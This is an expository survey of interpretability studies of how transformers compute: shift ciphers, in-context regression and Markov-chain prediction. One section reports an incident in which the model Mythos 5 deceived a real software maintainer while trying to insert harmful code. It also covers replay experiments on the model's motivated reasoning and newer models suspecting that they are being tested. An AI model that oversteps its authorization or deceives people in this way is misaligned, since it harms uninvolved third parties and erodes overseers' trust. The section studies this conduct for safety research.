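
GPT-4 sometimes answered with a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do", as expected from a general preference for probable text. But it also produced sentences about decryption and code breakers that had nothing to do with the message. Neither that preference nor recall of the cipher explains these errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues attribute them to the instructions, which contained words such as "cipher" and "decode" and so made related words more likely in the answer.

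In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) extended the design. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words using chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They varied the size of the shift and the probability of the word.

If a model moves through the alphabet one letter at a time, a larger shift requires more steps and gives it more chances to make an error. Decoding a seven-letter word with a shift of k takes 7k steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the model decodes the whole word correctly with probability p⁷ᵏ. The model could also go the other way around the alphabet, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward 1. It would then need only the smaller of k and 26 − k steps per letter. The table uses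 p = 0.99.

| Explanation | Shift 1 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 14 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls common ciphers | high | low | high | low | low |
| Guesses probable words | same | same | same | same | same |
| Noisy steps, backward only | 93% | 43% | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| Noisy steps, shorter way | 93% | 43% | 40% | 43% | 93% |

A shift of 13 is especially useful because accuracy should peak there if the model relies on recall, but should be lowest there if the model takes noisy steps by the shorter route. A shift of 1 separates these explanations poorly because it is both common and easy, so both predict high accuracy.

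The models' results showed signs of all the explanations. Accuracy mostly fell as the shift grew, then recovered towards 25, as expected if the models took noisy steps and sometimes went the shorter way around the alphabet. Accuracy also peaked at a shift of 13. When Prabhakar and colleagues varied only the word's probability, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%. They concluded that the models combined memorization with a genuine but probabilistic form of reasoning.

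The mixture is plausible, but the curves do not show how its parts combine. GPT-4 might take noisy steps and then correct the result towards a likely word, or it might sometimes take the steps and sometimes guess. The two processes could give similar curves when averaged over many words. The written steps give some further evidence, because a model that spells out the wrong letters and then gives the right word must have used something besides those letters. But a model's written steps need not match the computation that produced its answer.

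All these scores are out of date, since the models were released between 2020 and 2024. o1, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason at length, already did much better on rare versions of common tasks. But in a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Reasoning training had raised the scores without removing the influence of probability. Models released since then are far stronger, so GPT-4's error rates can't be used to estimate theirs.

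### A replay in which the target was real

In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, changed what a much newer model knew about its situation, instead of the rules of its task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how they tried to explain an incident from July of that year, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual safeguards, and that in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise.

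In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as invented characters in the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake, in which case it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Or it may have used the claim only as a justification and would have continued anyway. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original run.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, separated the rival explanations by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of its own progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the harmful code went in and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on, with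 another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise to check its understanding.

It took about four additions on average before Mythos 5 answered, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model therefore did use the summary, but the added facts affected its behavior less than the instruction not to attack.

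This weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues propose that it was engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that lets the model continue the task shapes how it interprets the evidence. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

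But errors could also all point one way because the model had learned that nearly everything in a security exercise is staged, rather than because it was biased towards finishing the task. Or the model may not have considered harm at all. Depending on the model, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. A model could answer a direct question about harm correctly and still never consider harm during the task, because the question itself raises the subject.

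Timing seems to matter too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its own replays, in which it warned Mythos 5 that its actions could harm real people. When the warning came before the attack, the share of runs in which the model attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of runs, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and suggests that the model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as already validated. A mistaken belief may therefore better explain why the model starts an attack than why it continues.

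The replay has a weakness that is hard to avoid. The researchers told the model that its target was real, but in the replay it was not, and a model that noticed this could have continued without intending to harm anyone. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it suspected a simulation too often. They think the problem was small for Mythos 5, but they base this on its written reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

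| Model | Attempts | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

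Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if the attack had been easier. The newer Anthropic models' low rates are also ambiguous. These models raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become more careful about harming people or better at recognizing a test, and the researchers say they cannot confidently tell which.

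## Which learning algorithm a transformer uses for regression from examples

Explanations such as "motivated reasoning" are hard to test because they don't predict exactly what a model will do. Researchers can get exact predictions by training a small transformer on a mathematical task that textbook algorithms solve. Each algorithm is then a hypothesis about how the network works, and it predicts a specific number for every input.

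The task is linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden list of coefficients, w, and the correct answer for an input x is y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. If w is (2, 1), the input (3, 4) has the answer 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The transformer receives several example pairs (x, y) and one more input, the query, for which it must predict y. Because the coefficients change from prompt to prompt, the network has to infer them from the examples or do something equivalent. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to examples in its input while its own weights stay fixed.

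### Four ways to fit one example

The single pair x = (3, 4), y = 10 does not determine the coefficients, because infinitely many choices fit it exactly, including (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.6). Four textbook procedures handle this differently.

Minimum-norm least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error. If several sets of coefficients tie, it chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. For one pair this gives w = yx/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared entries of x. Here |x|² is 25, so w is (1.2, 1.6).

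Ridge regression also penalizes large coefficients by adding λ times their sum of squares to the squared error. For a single pair (x, y), this gives w = yx/(|x|² + λ). With λ = 25, w is (0.6, 0.8).

Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Its first step gives w = ηyx, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, w is (0.3, 0.4) after the first step, and each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error.

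Newton-type iteration reaches the least-squares answer without a division. It starts with a guess m for 1/|x|² and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − |x|²m². If |x|² is 25, a first guess of 0.02 becomes 0.03, then 0.0375, then 0.0398, approaching the correct value of 0.04. With several examples, |x|² becomes a matrix and the procedure finds its inverse.

The prediction for the query (1, 0) equals the first coefficient. The table gives each procedure's prediction for the original pair and for the same pair with x and y both divided by ten or both multiplied by ten. The Newton row assumes that the first guess is inversely proportional to |x|².

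| Procedure | x = (0.3, 0.4), y = 1 | x = (3, 4), y = 10 | x = (30, 40), y = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ridge, penalty 25 | 0.012 | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| One gradient step of size 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Two Newton rounds | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Multiplying x by ten separates gradient descent from the other two methods, because a step of 0.01 is then far too large. It also makes least squares and ridge nearly indistinguishable, since a penalty of 25 is small compared with an |x|² of 2,500. Dividing x by ten separates least squares from ridge but leaves ridge close to the gradient step.

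No prompt can separate least squares from a Newton iteration run to convergence, because both give the same answer. Gradient descent started from zero also converges to that answer if its steps are small enough, so "least squares" describes an answer that several procedures can reach.

A trained network could plausibly be using least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that least squares recovers the hidden coefficients from enough noise-free examples. Ridge regression is the best choice when the coefficients and the noise in the answers both follow normal distributions. Gradient descent gives an approximation when computation is limited.

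### A close match to least squares

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 32 million random prompts. Each input and each vector of hidden coefficients had 20 entries drawn from a normal distribution, and the answers contained no noise. They scaled the error so that always answering zero scores 1.

Least squares makes no error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, while simpler procedures, such as averaging the answers of the nearest examples, did far worse. Memorization could not explain the result, because even the best of the 32 million sets of coefficients used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

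The researchers then changed the prompts without retraining the network. Least squares would score 0 in every row below.

| Change to the prompt | Error with 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to 10 of the 20 dimensions | 0.00057 |
| Examples share one pattern of plus and minus signs, query usually has another | 0.004 |
| Hidden coefficients tripled | 0.028 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
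| Inputs divided by three | 0.30 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

The row on signs is evidence against a nearest-neighbour procedure, which should do badly when the query lies far from every example. Another test, by Garg and colleagues, separated least squares from ridge regression by adding noise to the answers. A suitable ridge penalty would have reduced the error, but the network mostly stayed close to plain least squares. Its error also peaked when the number of examples was near the number of dimensions, as the error of least squares does on noisy data.

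Garg and colleagues concluded that the network had learned linear regression with some generality. This is a weaker claim than saying the network runs least squares, and the last two rows of the table fit that stronger claim poorly.

### Prompts with too few examples

With 20 or more noise-free examples, only one set of coefficients fits, so every good method gives the same answer. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues therefore looked closely at prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. They measured the squared difference between the network's prediction and each candidate method's, regardless of which was correct.

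On eight-dimensional problems, a 16-layer network differed from minimum-norm least squares by less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. It was clearly further from ridge with a fixed penalty, a single gradient step and nearest neighbours. When the researchers added noise, the ridge penalty that best matched the network rose with it. At every noise level they tried, that penalty also gave the smallest average error. So the idea that the network makes the best prediction given the data it was trained on fitted its behaviour better than any one formula did.

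The best-matching algorithm also depended on the size of the network, so a finding about one transformer may not hold for another. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares.

These comparisons used only the transformer's outputs. To study how it computes them, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from its internal activity. In a four-dimensional problem, the probes could read the sum of the products yx over all the examples at around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients at around layer 12. This order suggests that the transformer calculates in stages. But all four candidate algorithms use the sum of yx, so finding it does not favour any of them. A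 probe can also find a quantity that the transformer never uses.

Researchers have also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a gradient step or a ridge update. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gave a construction that computes ridge regression to any desired precision. These proofs show what a transformer can compute, but they are not evidence that training finds the constructed weights.

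### One attention layer and one gradient step

The best evidence for gradient descent comes from a much simpler network whose weights researchers could compare directly with a construction. An attention layer compares the query with each example and adds up information from the examples, weighted by the results of the comparison. Standard transformers first pass the results through a function called softmax, which makes the weightings positive and makes them sum to one. Without softmax, one layer can compute

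η × the sum over all examples of yᵢ(xᵢ · query).

This is exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero. For the pair above, it gives 0.01 × 10 × (3 × 1 + 4 × 0) = 0.3.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples. Its predictions and their sensitivity to changes in the query agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step. After correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well.

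When the layer then received inputs from a wider range than in training, its error rose sharply, and so did the error of gradient descent with a step size tuned to the training range. This failure supported the hypothesis that the layer performs gradient descent with a fixed step size, because the hypothesis predicts it.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) makes the finding less surprising. It proves that a layer of this kind can do no better on the task than one gradient step, so successful training should lead to something equivalent.

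Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely, doing better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, they had to tune ten numbers, a step size and one other for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights then no longer worked with their simple correction. The trained networks also matched gradient descent less closely with softmax restored.

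The AI Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* argues that GD++ has enough adjustable parameters to be fitted after the fact, and that two models can make the same predictions while running different algorithms. The first objection has some force, although GD++ also tracked the deeper networks' errors on inputs outside the training range. The second does little to weaken the one-layer result, which rests on the weights as well as the predictions. But a single layer without softmax can compute so few functions that this result is only weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

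### Progress from layer to layer

A full-size transformer ends close to the least-squares answer, which both gradient descent and Newton iteration eventually reach. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how quickly the answer improves from layer to layer. They froze a trained 12-layer transformer and trained a separate readout for each layer to predict y from that layer's activity. They then found the number of gradient descent steps or Newton iterations that gave errors most similar to each layer's.

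The one-pair example shows why speed distinguishes the two methods. Each gradient step leaves three quarters of the remaining error, so reducing the error to 1/256 of its original size takes 20 steps. Each Newton round squares the remaining fraction, so the error falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256 in three rounds.

Between layers 3 and 9, each additional transformer layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

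Fu and colleagues also built inputs on which the two methods should differ in their final output. The variance of the inputs was 100 times as large in half of the dimensions as in the other half, and the directions changed with every prompt. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steep directions, so it makes very slow progress along the shallow ones. It needed 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer performed like 21 rounds of Newton's method, as it did on ordinary inputs.

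This is strong evidence that the network does not take one plain gradient step per layer, because 12 layers would allow only 12 steps, far fewer than 2,000. It does not show that the network uses Newton iteration specifically. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that also uses the curvature of the error. Another such method, BFGS, showed a similar layer-by-layer match. They also mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and others that a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton iteration and converges about as fast. The GD++ and second-order hypotheses may therefore be more similar than they sound.

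The paper's proof does not show that the trained network runs Newton's method either. It constructs a transformer that runs k Newton rounds in k + 8 layers, so a 12-layer network built this way could run only four. The trained network matched 21 rounds, so it cannot be following that construction, though it may run something that converges at a similar rate. The readouts are also an indirect measurement, because a newly trained readout can extract a better answer from a layer than later layers use.

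### Larger answers and unfamiliar directions

Two studies from 2025 again examined networks' outputs, this time on prompts unlike their training data. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with 20 examples and five hidden coefficients. They then tested it on prompts with larger coefficients, and therefore larger answers y, while drawing the inputs x as before.

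Multiplying only y by ten is fairer to gradient descent than multiplying both x and y, because the largest safe step size depends only on x. If x stays at (3, 4) and y becomes 100, least squares predicts 12, ridge 6, one gradient step 3 and two Newton rounds 11.25. Each prediction is ten times what it was, so the errors should also grow tenfold and the squared errors a hundredfold. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 100 million, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at about the same order of precision.

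The result is evidence against all four procedures, at least as exact procedures that work on numbers of any size. Earlier comparisons could easily have missed the problem, because they counted a squared difference below 0.01 as close agreement. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers, precision hardly improved beyond 32 layers. The deepest ones had a squared error of about 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times that of gradient descent run to convergence.

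The researchers traced part of the trouble to multiplication, which every candidate algorithm needs. They proved that a single softmax attention layer cannot square all numbers exactly. An eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply reached a squared error of about 10⁻⁶, whereas two layers were enough to reach 10⁻⁸ on copying and on fixed linear operations. The researchers also trained networks with a different design, which can multiply exactly, to carry out single gradient steps. When applied repeatedly, one of these networks lost 10,000 times less accuracy on the enlarged answers than the transformer did, so a network that carries out gradient steps can pass the test.

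Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead. Each input had 20 entries, but the training inputs all lay in a ten-dimensional subspace. The researchers then tested the network on inputs from the ten perpendicular dimensions and from the whole space. Given enough examples, least squares works equally well in any direction. The transformer did well in the training subspace but badly outside it, and its error grew gradually as the inputs included more of the unfamiliar directions.

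Garg and colleagues had also tested their network on inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace, and it had passed. But they had trained it on all 20 dimensions, so the test only removed directions it had already seen. Hill and colleagues added directions that were absent from training, which is a much harder test of whether a network's procedure is general.

They also repeated the scaling test, multiplying the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. A transformer trained at one scale made rapidly larger errors as the inputs moved away from that scale, while the errors of least squares and ridge stayed almost flat. Training at scales 1, 2 and 3 substantially reduced this growth in error. A network trained on noisy answers behaved much like ridge even when the test prompts had no noise. The training data thus affects both which formula best fits the network's behavior and the range of inputs over which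 it fits.

Another test alters a prompt so that either the transformer or least squares predicts wrongly, then checks whether the other makes a similar error. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) changed examples in a prompt to push the prediction towards a chosen wrong value. If a transformer ran least squares, the same altered prompt should have pushed both predictions the same way. Prompts altered to cause errors in least squares did have similar effects on some kinds of transformer, but those altered to cause errors in transformers often left the two predictions far apart, especially when the chosen value was unlike anything in training.

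### What a failure outside the training range rules out

A network that ran least squares as a general-purpose algorithm would succeed on every prompt with enough noise-free examples, whatever the scale or direction of the inputs. The transformers in these studies failed on some such prompts, so they were not running general-purpose least squares. Hill and colleagues claim too much when they say that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalize. Some versions of these rules also fail outside the range they were tuned for.

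Suppose a two-layer network takes two gradient steps, of sizes 1 and 0.25, and each training prompt contains one pair with |x|² equal to 1 or 4. A step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η|x|². The first step therefore removes the whole error when |x|² is 1, and the second removes it when |x|² is 4, so the network fits every training example perfectly. Tripling an input with |x|² = 1 raises |x|² to 9, and the steps then multiply the error by −8 and −1.25. The final error is ten times the initial error, even though the network has carried out gradient descent exactly.

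Theory suggests that trained networks can behave like this. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analysed a simplified transformer and found that it tolerated some changes to the prompts, but not a change in the distribution of the inputs. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proved that a network with several layers and no softmax can have the lowest possible error on its training distribution and still have errors elsewhere that grow exponentially with depth. The same design can also solve every problem within a wide range, so low training error alone does not determine which solution training finds.

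The transformer might also be using a restricted form of least squares. Hill and colleagues tested one version, in which the network ignores the unfamiliar directions and applies least squares to the rest. The transformer's errors did not match this procedure, which is good evidence against it. But the network may not ignore the unfamiliar directions. Its inputs did not vary in those directions for nearly all of training, so the weights that process them received little or no useful feedback. At test time, those weights could have fed meaningless numbers into an otherwise sound calculation.

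Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the inputs covered all 20 dimensions and only the hidden coefficients were confined to a subspace. The network again failed when the coefficients came from outside the subspace. On familiar prompts, its error levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions (5, 10 or 15), whereas ordinary least squares would need 20. Least squares restricted to coefficients in the subspace would need no more examples than the network did, and it would also fail when the coefficients lay elsewhere, so the failure in this experiment fits restricted least squares quite well.

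The restricted hypothesis is compatible with any failure unless it specifies where and how the algorithm should stop working. The two-step example specifies both, because it predicts the size and sign of the error for every |x|². A researcher could compare such predictions with a network's wrong answers instead of recording only that it failed. The multiplication problem suggests another prediction, that a network whose multiplier is inaccurate for numbers of certain sizes should make errors at those sizes.

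Internal measurements can narrow the choice further, but they don't always identify a single algorithm. Hill and colleagues found a pattern in the network's final internal activity that appeared for 94% of prompts from the training subspace and only 19% of prompts from the perpendicular one. The pattern helps detect unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show which procedure the network uses on familiar ones.

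*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) started instead from a constructed solution, a set of weights that computes the least-squares answer without iteration. It reports that some small trained transformers mainly use this method. These networks also contained a second mechanism that brought their answers closer to least squares. All the queries came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the experiment did not test whether the two mechanisms would fail on different inputs.

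## Predicting Markov chains by memorizing or generalizing

The rival algorithms for regression all computed their answers from the examples in the prompt. A network can also do well by recognizing which training task a prompt came from and recalling its answer. Researchers have compared these two strategies in small transformers that predict Markov chains.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between a fixed set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. From state A, a two-state chain might move to state B 90% of the time and stay at A 10% of the time, with another pair of probabilities for B. The table of all these probabilities is the chain's transition matrix.

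Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They generated K random Markov chains with ten states each and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from those chains. The sequences were not labeled by chain. They then tested the network on new sequences from the same chains and on sequences from new chains.

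### Four ways to predict the next state

A predictor can count what happens in the sequence itself, or it can use the sequence to identify a training chain. Either method can use the frequency of each state or the transitions from one state to the next, which gives four candidate predictors.

| Predictor | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Frequency counting | Gives each state the share it has had in the sequence so far |
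| Transition counting | Gives each state the share it has had among the states that followed the current one |
| Frequency matching | Weights the training chains by how well they fit the state frequencies, then averages their transition probabilities |
| Transition matching | Does the same, but weights the chains by how well they fit the observed transitions |

The two counting predictors generalize, because they work equally well on old and new chains. The two matching predictors rely on memorized chains.

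In a simplified example, the context is A B A B A and there are only two training chains. The "swapping" chain changes state 90% of the time. The "sticky" chain moves from A to B 20% of the time and from B to A 30% of the time. In the long run, the swapping chain spends half its time in A and the sticky chain 60%. The table gives the probability each predictor assigns to B as the next state, for this context and for the same letters in a different order.

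| Predictor | After A B A B A | After A A B B A |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Transition counting | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Frequency matching | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Transition matching | 0.90 | 0.32 |

In A B A B A, three of the five letters are A, so frequency counting predicts A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Both moves out of A went to B, so transition counting predicts B with certainty. The letter frequencies fit the two training chains almost equally well, so frequency matching gives a prediction between their 0.9 and 0.2. The whole sequence, including its first state, is about 150 times as probable under the swapping chain as under the other, so transition matching gives almost the same prediction as the swapping chain.

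Two observations are too few to justify a probability of 1.00. In practice, researchers use counting predictors that add one to every count, which lowers the 1.00 to 0.75 and changes the 0.6 for A to 0.57. For transition counting, adding one gives exactly the best prediction if every set of transition probabilities was equally likely beforehand. Each of the four predictors is Bayesian in the sense that it makes the best use of one kind of evidence, given an assumption about which chains are possible. Researchers can therefore measure how far a network's outputs are from those of each predictor.

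### Shuffled contexts and unfamiliar chains

The second column of the table is a small version of a test that Park and colleagues ran. They shuffled the states in a context, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the transitions, and measured how much worse the network's predictions became. If the predictions became much worse, the network had been using transitions.

To tell whether the network was matching or counting, they gave it a sequence from a new chain and inferred a transition matrix from its predictions. They then compared this matrix with the training chains and with an equal number of new random chains. If the network counts, its matrix should be no closer to the training chains than to the random ones.

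Training chains are much less useful for this comparison, because transition matching and transition counting both reach the right probabilities given a long enough sequence. They differ mainly in how much context they need. With 128 training chains, matching is close to its best after roughly 100 states, while counting needs about 10,000 to do comparably well. On a new chain, more context helps counting but can hurt matching, which settles on the nearest training chain. Park and colleagues found that with ten states, that chain is usually a worse guide than the average of all the training chains.

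The most extreme input was the repeated sequence 0, 1, 2, which a random chain would almost never produce. A network in its transition-counting stage continued the pattern perfectly. One that mostly used frequency counting gave the same probabilities whatever the last state was. Further training turned the transition-counting network into a transition matcher. It then produced a different sequence, apparently from the most similar training chain, and its accuracy fell to one third.

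### Four phases of training

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) repeated the experiment and then looked for the circuit (the set of connections inside the network that carries out a procedure) behind each kind of behaviour. Their sequences had up to 256 states, and the network represented each position by 64 numbers.

To decide which predictor a network resembled, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a predictor gives the next state s the probability p(s) and the network gives it q(s), the divergence is Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)]. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the predictor gives B a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Gibson and colleagues averaged this over all positions in a sequence and then over sequences:

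D = ½ × (average over the K old chains) + ½ × (average over new chains).

Giving the new chains half the weight keeps matching and counting from appearing nearly equivalent just because they agree on the training chains. The measure can still be misleading. With many training chains, the network looked close to both frequency predictors early in training, because both give fairly even probabilities to all ten states. In a variant where most transitions were rare, the ideal matching predictor made such extreme predictions on new chains that the network did not resemble it, although the training error indicated that the network had memorized.

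Gibson and colleagues varied K and followed each network through up to a million training steps. The best-matching predictor changed as follows.

| Training chains | Early | Later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | frequency counting | frequency matching | transition matching |
| About 94 to 7,000 | frequency counting | transition counting | transition matching |
| More than about 7,000 | frequency counting | transition counting | transition counting |

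The change to transition counting was abrupt, while the change from frequency matching to transition matching was gradual. In the middle row, a network that predicts new chains very well loses this ability with more training, because matching gives a lower error on the training chains. The limit of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how quickly the time before memorization grows with K. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks memorize gives a limit near 5,000.

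The limit of 94 seems to depend on how quickly two competing circuits form. When the researchers slowed the learning of a component needed for transition counting, the limit roughly doubled. When they gave the network a label identifying the chain, which makes memorizing easier, the limit rose about tenfold. Near the limit, the outcome depends on chance. Of 64 copies trained with K = 94 and different random seeds, some soon learned transition counting and others had not after 50,000 steps. As with the hundred copies of BERT, the training recipe alone does not determine what a network computes.

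### Attention patterns and cut connections

Each layer of these transformers has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Gibson and colleagues measured how much the first layer attended to the previous state, and how much the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They also calculated the effective number of positions each layer attended to, which is 1 if all the attention goes to one position and 100 if it is spread evenly over 100.

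| Behaviour | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting or matching | spread over the sequence | not needed |
| Transition counting | previous state | states that followed the current one before |
| Transition matching | previous state | spread over the sequence |

These patterns changed at the same points in training as the behaviour. But they don't separate frequency counting from frequency matching, and a layer can attend to something that has no effect on the output. Park and colleagues had seen similar patterns, but called them only "consistent" with their four algorithms and left causal experiments for later.

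Gibson and colleagues carried out such experiments by cutting connections. They treated the network as a graph in which each block sends a vector, a list of numbers, to later blocks. They ran 512 sequences through the network and recorded the vectors on every connection. Then they replaced the vector on one connection with its average over the 512 sequences, which removes information specific to each sequence, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. They kept the connections where this replacement changed the predictions most.

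Removing connections one at a time can miss a connection that has a backup. The researchers therefore also cut all the connections outside their circuit together, and tried adding single connections to the remaining circuit and removing single connections from it. After small corrections, the reduced networks still behaved much like the full ones.

In both frequency circuits, the first attention layer averages the states in the sequence. In the counting circuit, a feedforward block then turns this average into a prediction without using the current state. The matching circuit combines the average with the current state and uses both feedforward blocks to retrieve a memorized transition matrix. The two circuits have the same attention pattern, but they can be distinguished by whether they use the current state.

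### Counting transitions with an induction head

The transition-counting circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention steps that researchers had already found in large language models. It works like this on the sequence A B A B A.

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position, in a part of the representation that doesn't interfere with the current state. The second position now holds "B, after A", the third "A, after B", and so on.
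2. The second attention layer compares the current state, A, with the stored previous states. It finds matches at the second and fourth positions.
3. It averages the current states at those positions. Both are B, so the average is B with a weight of 1.
4. A feedforward block turns the average into probabilities.

The trained network's second attention layer mostly compared and averaged the outputs of the first feedforward block, rather than working directly on the states and the copies as in this standard description. Gibson and colleagues consider the two arrangements functionally equivalent, so even the term "induction head" covers more than one way of wiring the same calculation.

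It also covers more than one calculation. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that strict counting is the limiting case in which attention goes exclusively to exact matches. With softer matching, positions that don't match also contribute. In their construction for a chain that depends on one previous state, a match gets e^β times the weight of a mismatch. The sequence A B A B A has two matches, both B, and two mismatches, both A, so the probability that B comes next is e^β/(e^β + 1). This is 0.50 when β is 0, 0.88 when β is 2 and 0.99 when β is 5.

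D'Angelo and colleagues also proved that a special marker at the start of the sequence lets the same circuit add a constant to its counts, much like adding one to each. In their experiments on chains that depend on several previous states, trained transformers used both kinds of smoothing. Finding an induction head therefore narrows down the procedure, but the exact predictions depend on how sharply the head matches and whether the sequence has a start marker.

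### Recognizing a chain from an average

For transition matching, the network uses a different circuit. Gibson and colleagues describe it as an encoder, a pool and a decoder:

φ = average of λ(previous state, current state) over the sequence,

prediction = ψ(current state, φ).

The first attention layer again fetches the previous state. The first feedforward block is the encoder λ, which turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer is the pool, which averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result, φ, is called a task vector because it indicates which chain the sequence came from. The second feedforward block is the decoder ψ, which combines φ with the current state to produce the probabilities.

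The encoder has to be nonlinear, meaning it cannot just add a contribution from the previous state to one from the current state. In the earlier table, the context A B A B A contains the pairs AB, BA, AB and BA, and the context A A B B A contains AA, AB, BB and BA. In both lists, A comes first twice and second twice, and so does B. An encoder that added separate contributions would therefore give both contexts the same average, and the decoder could not tell them apart. An encoder with a separate code for each pair gives them different averages.

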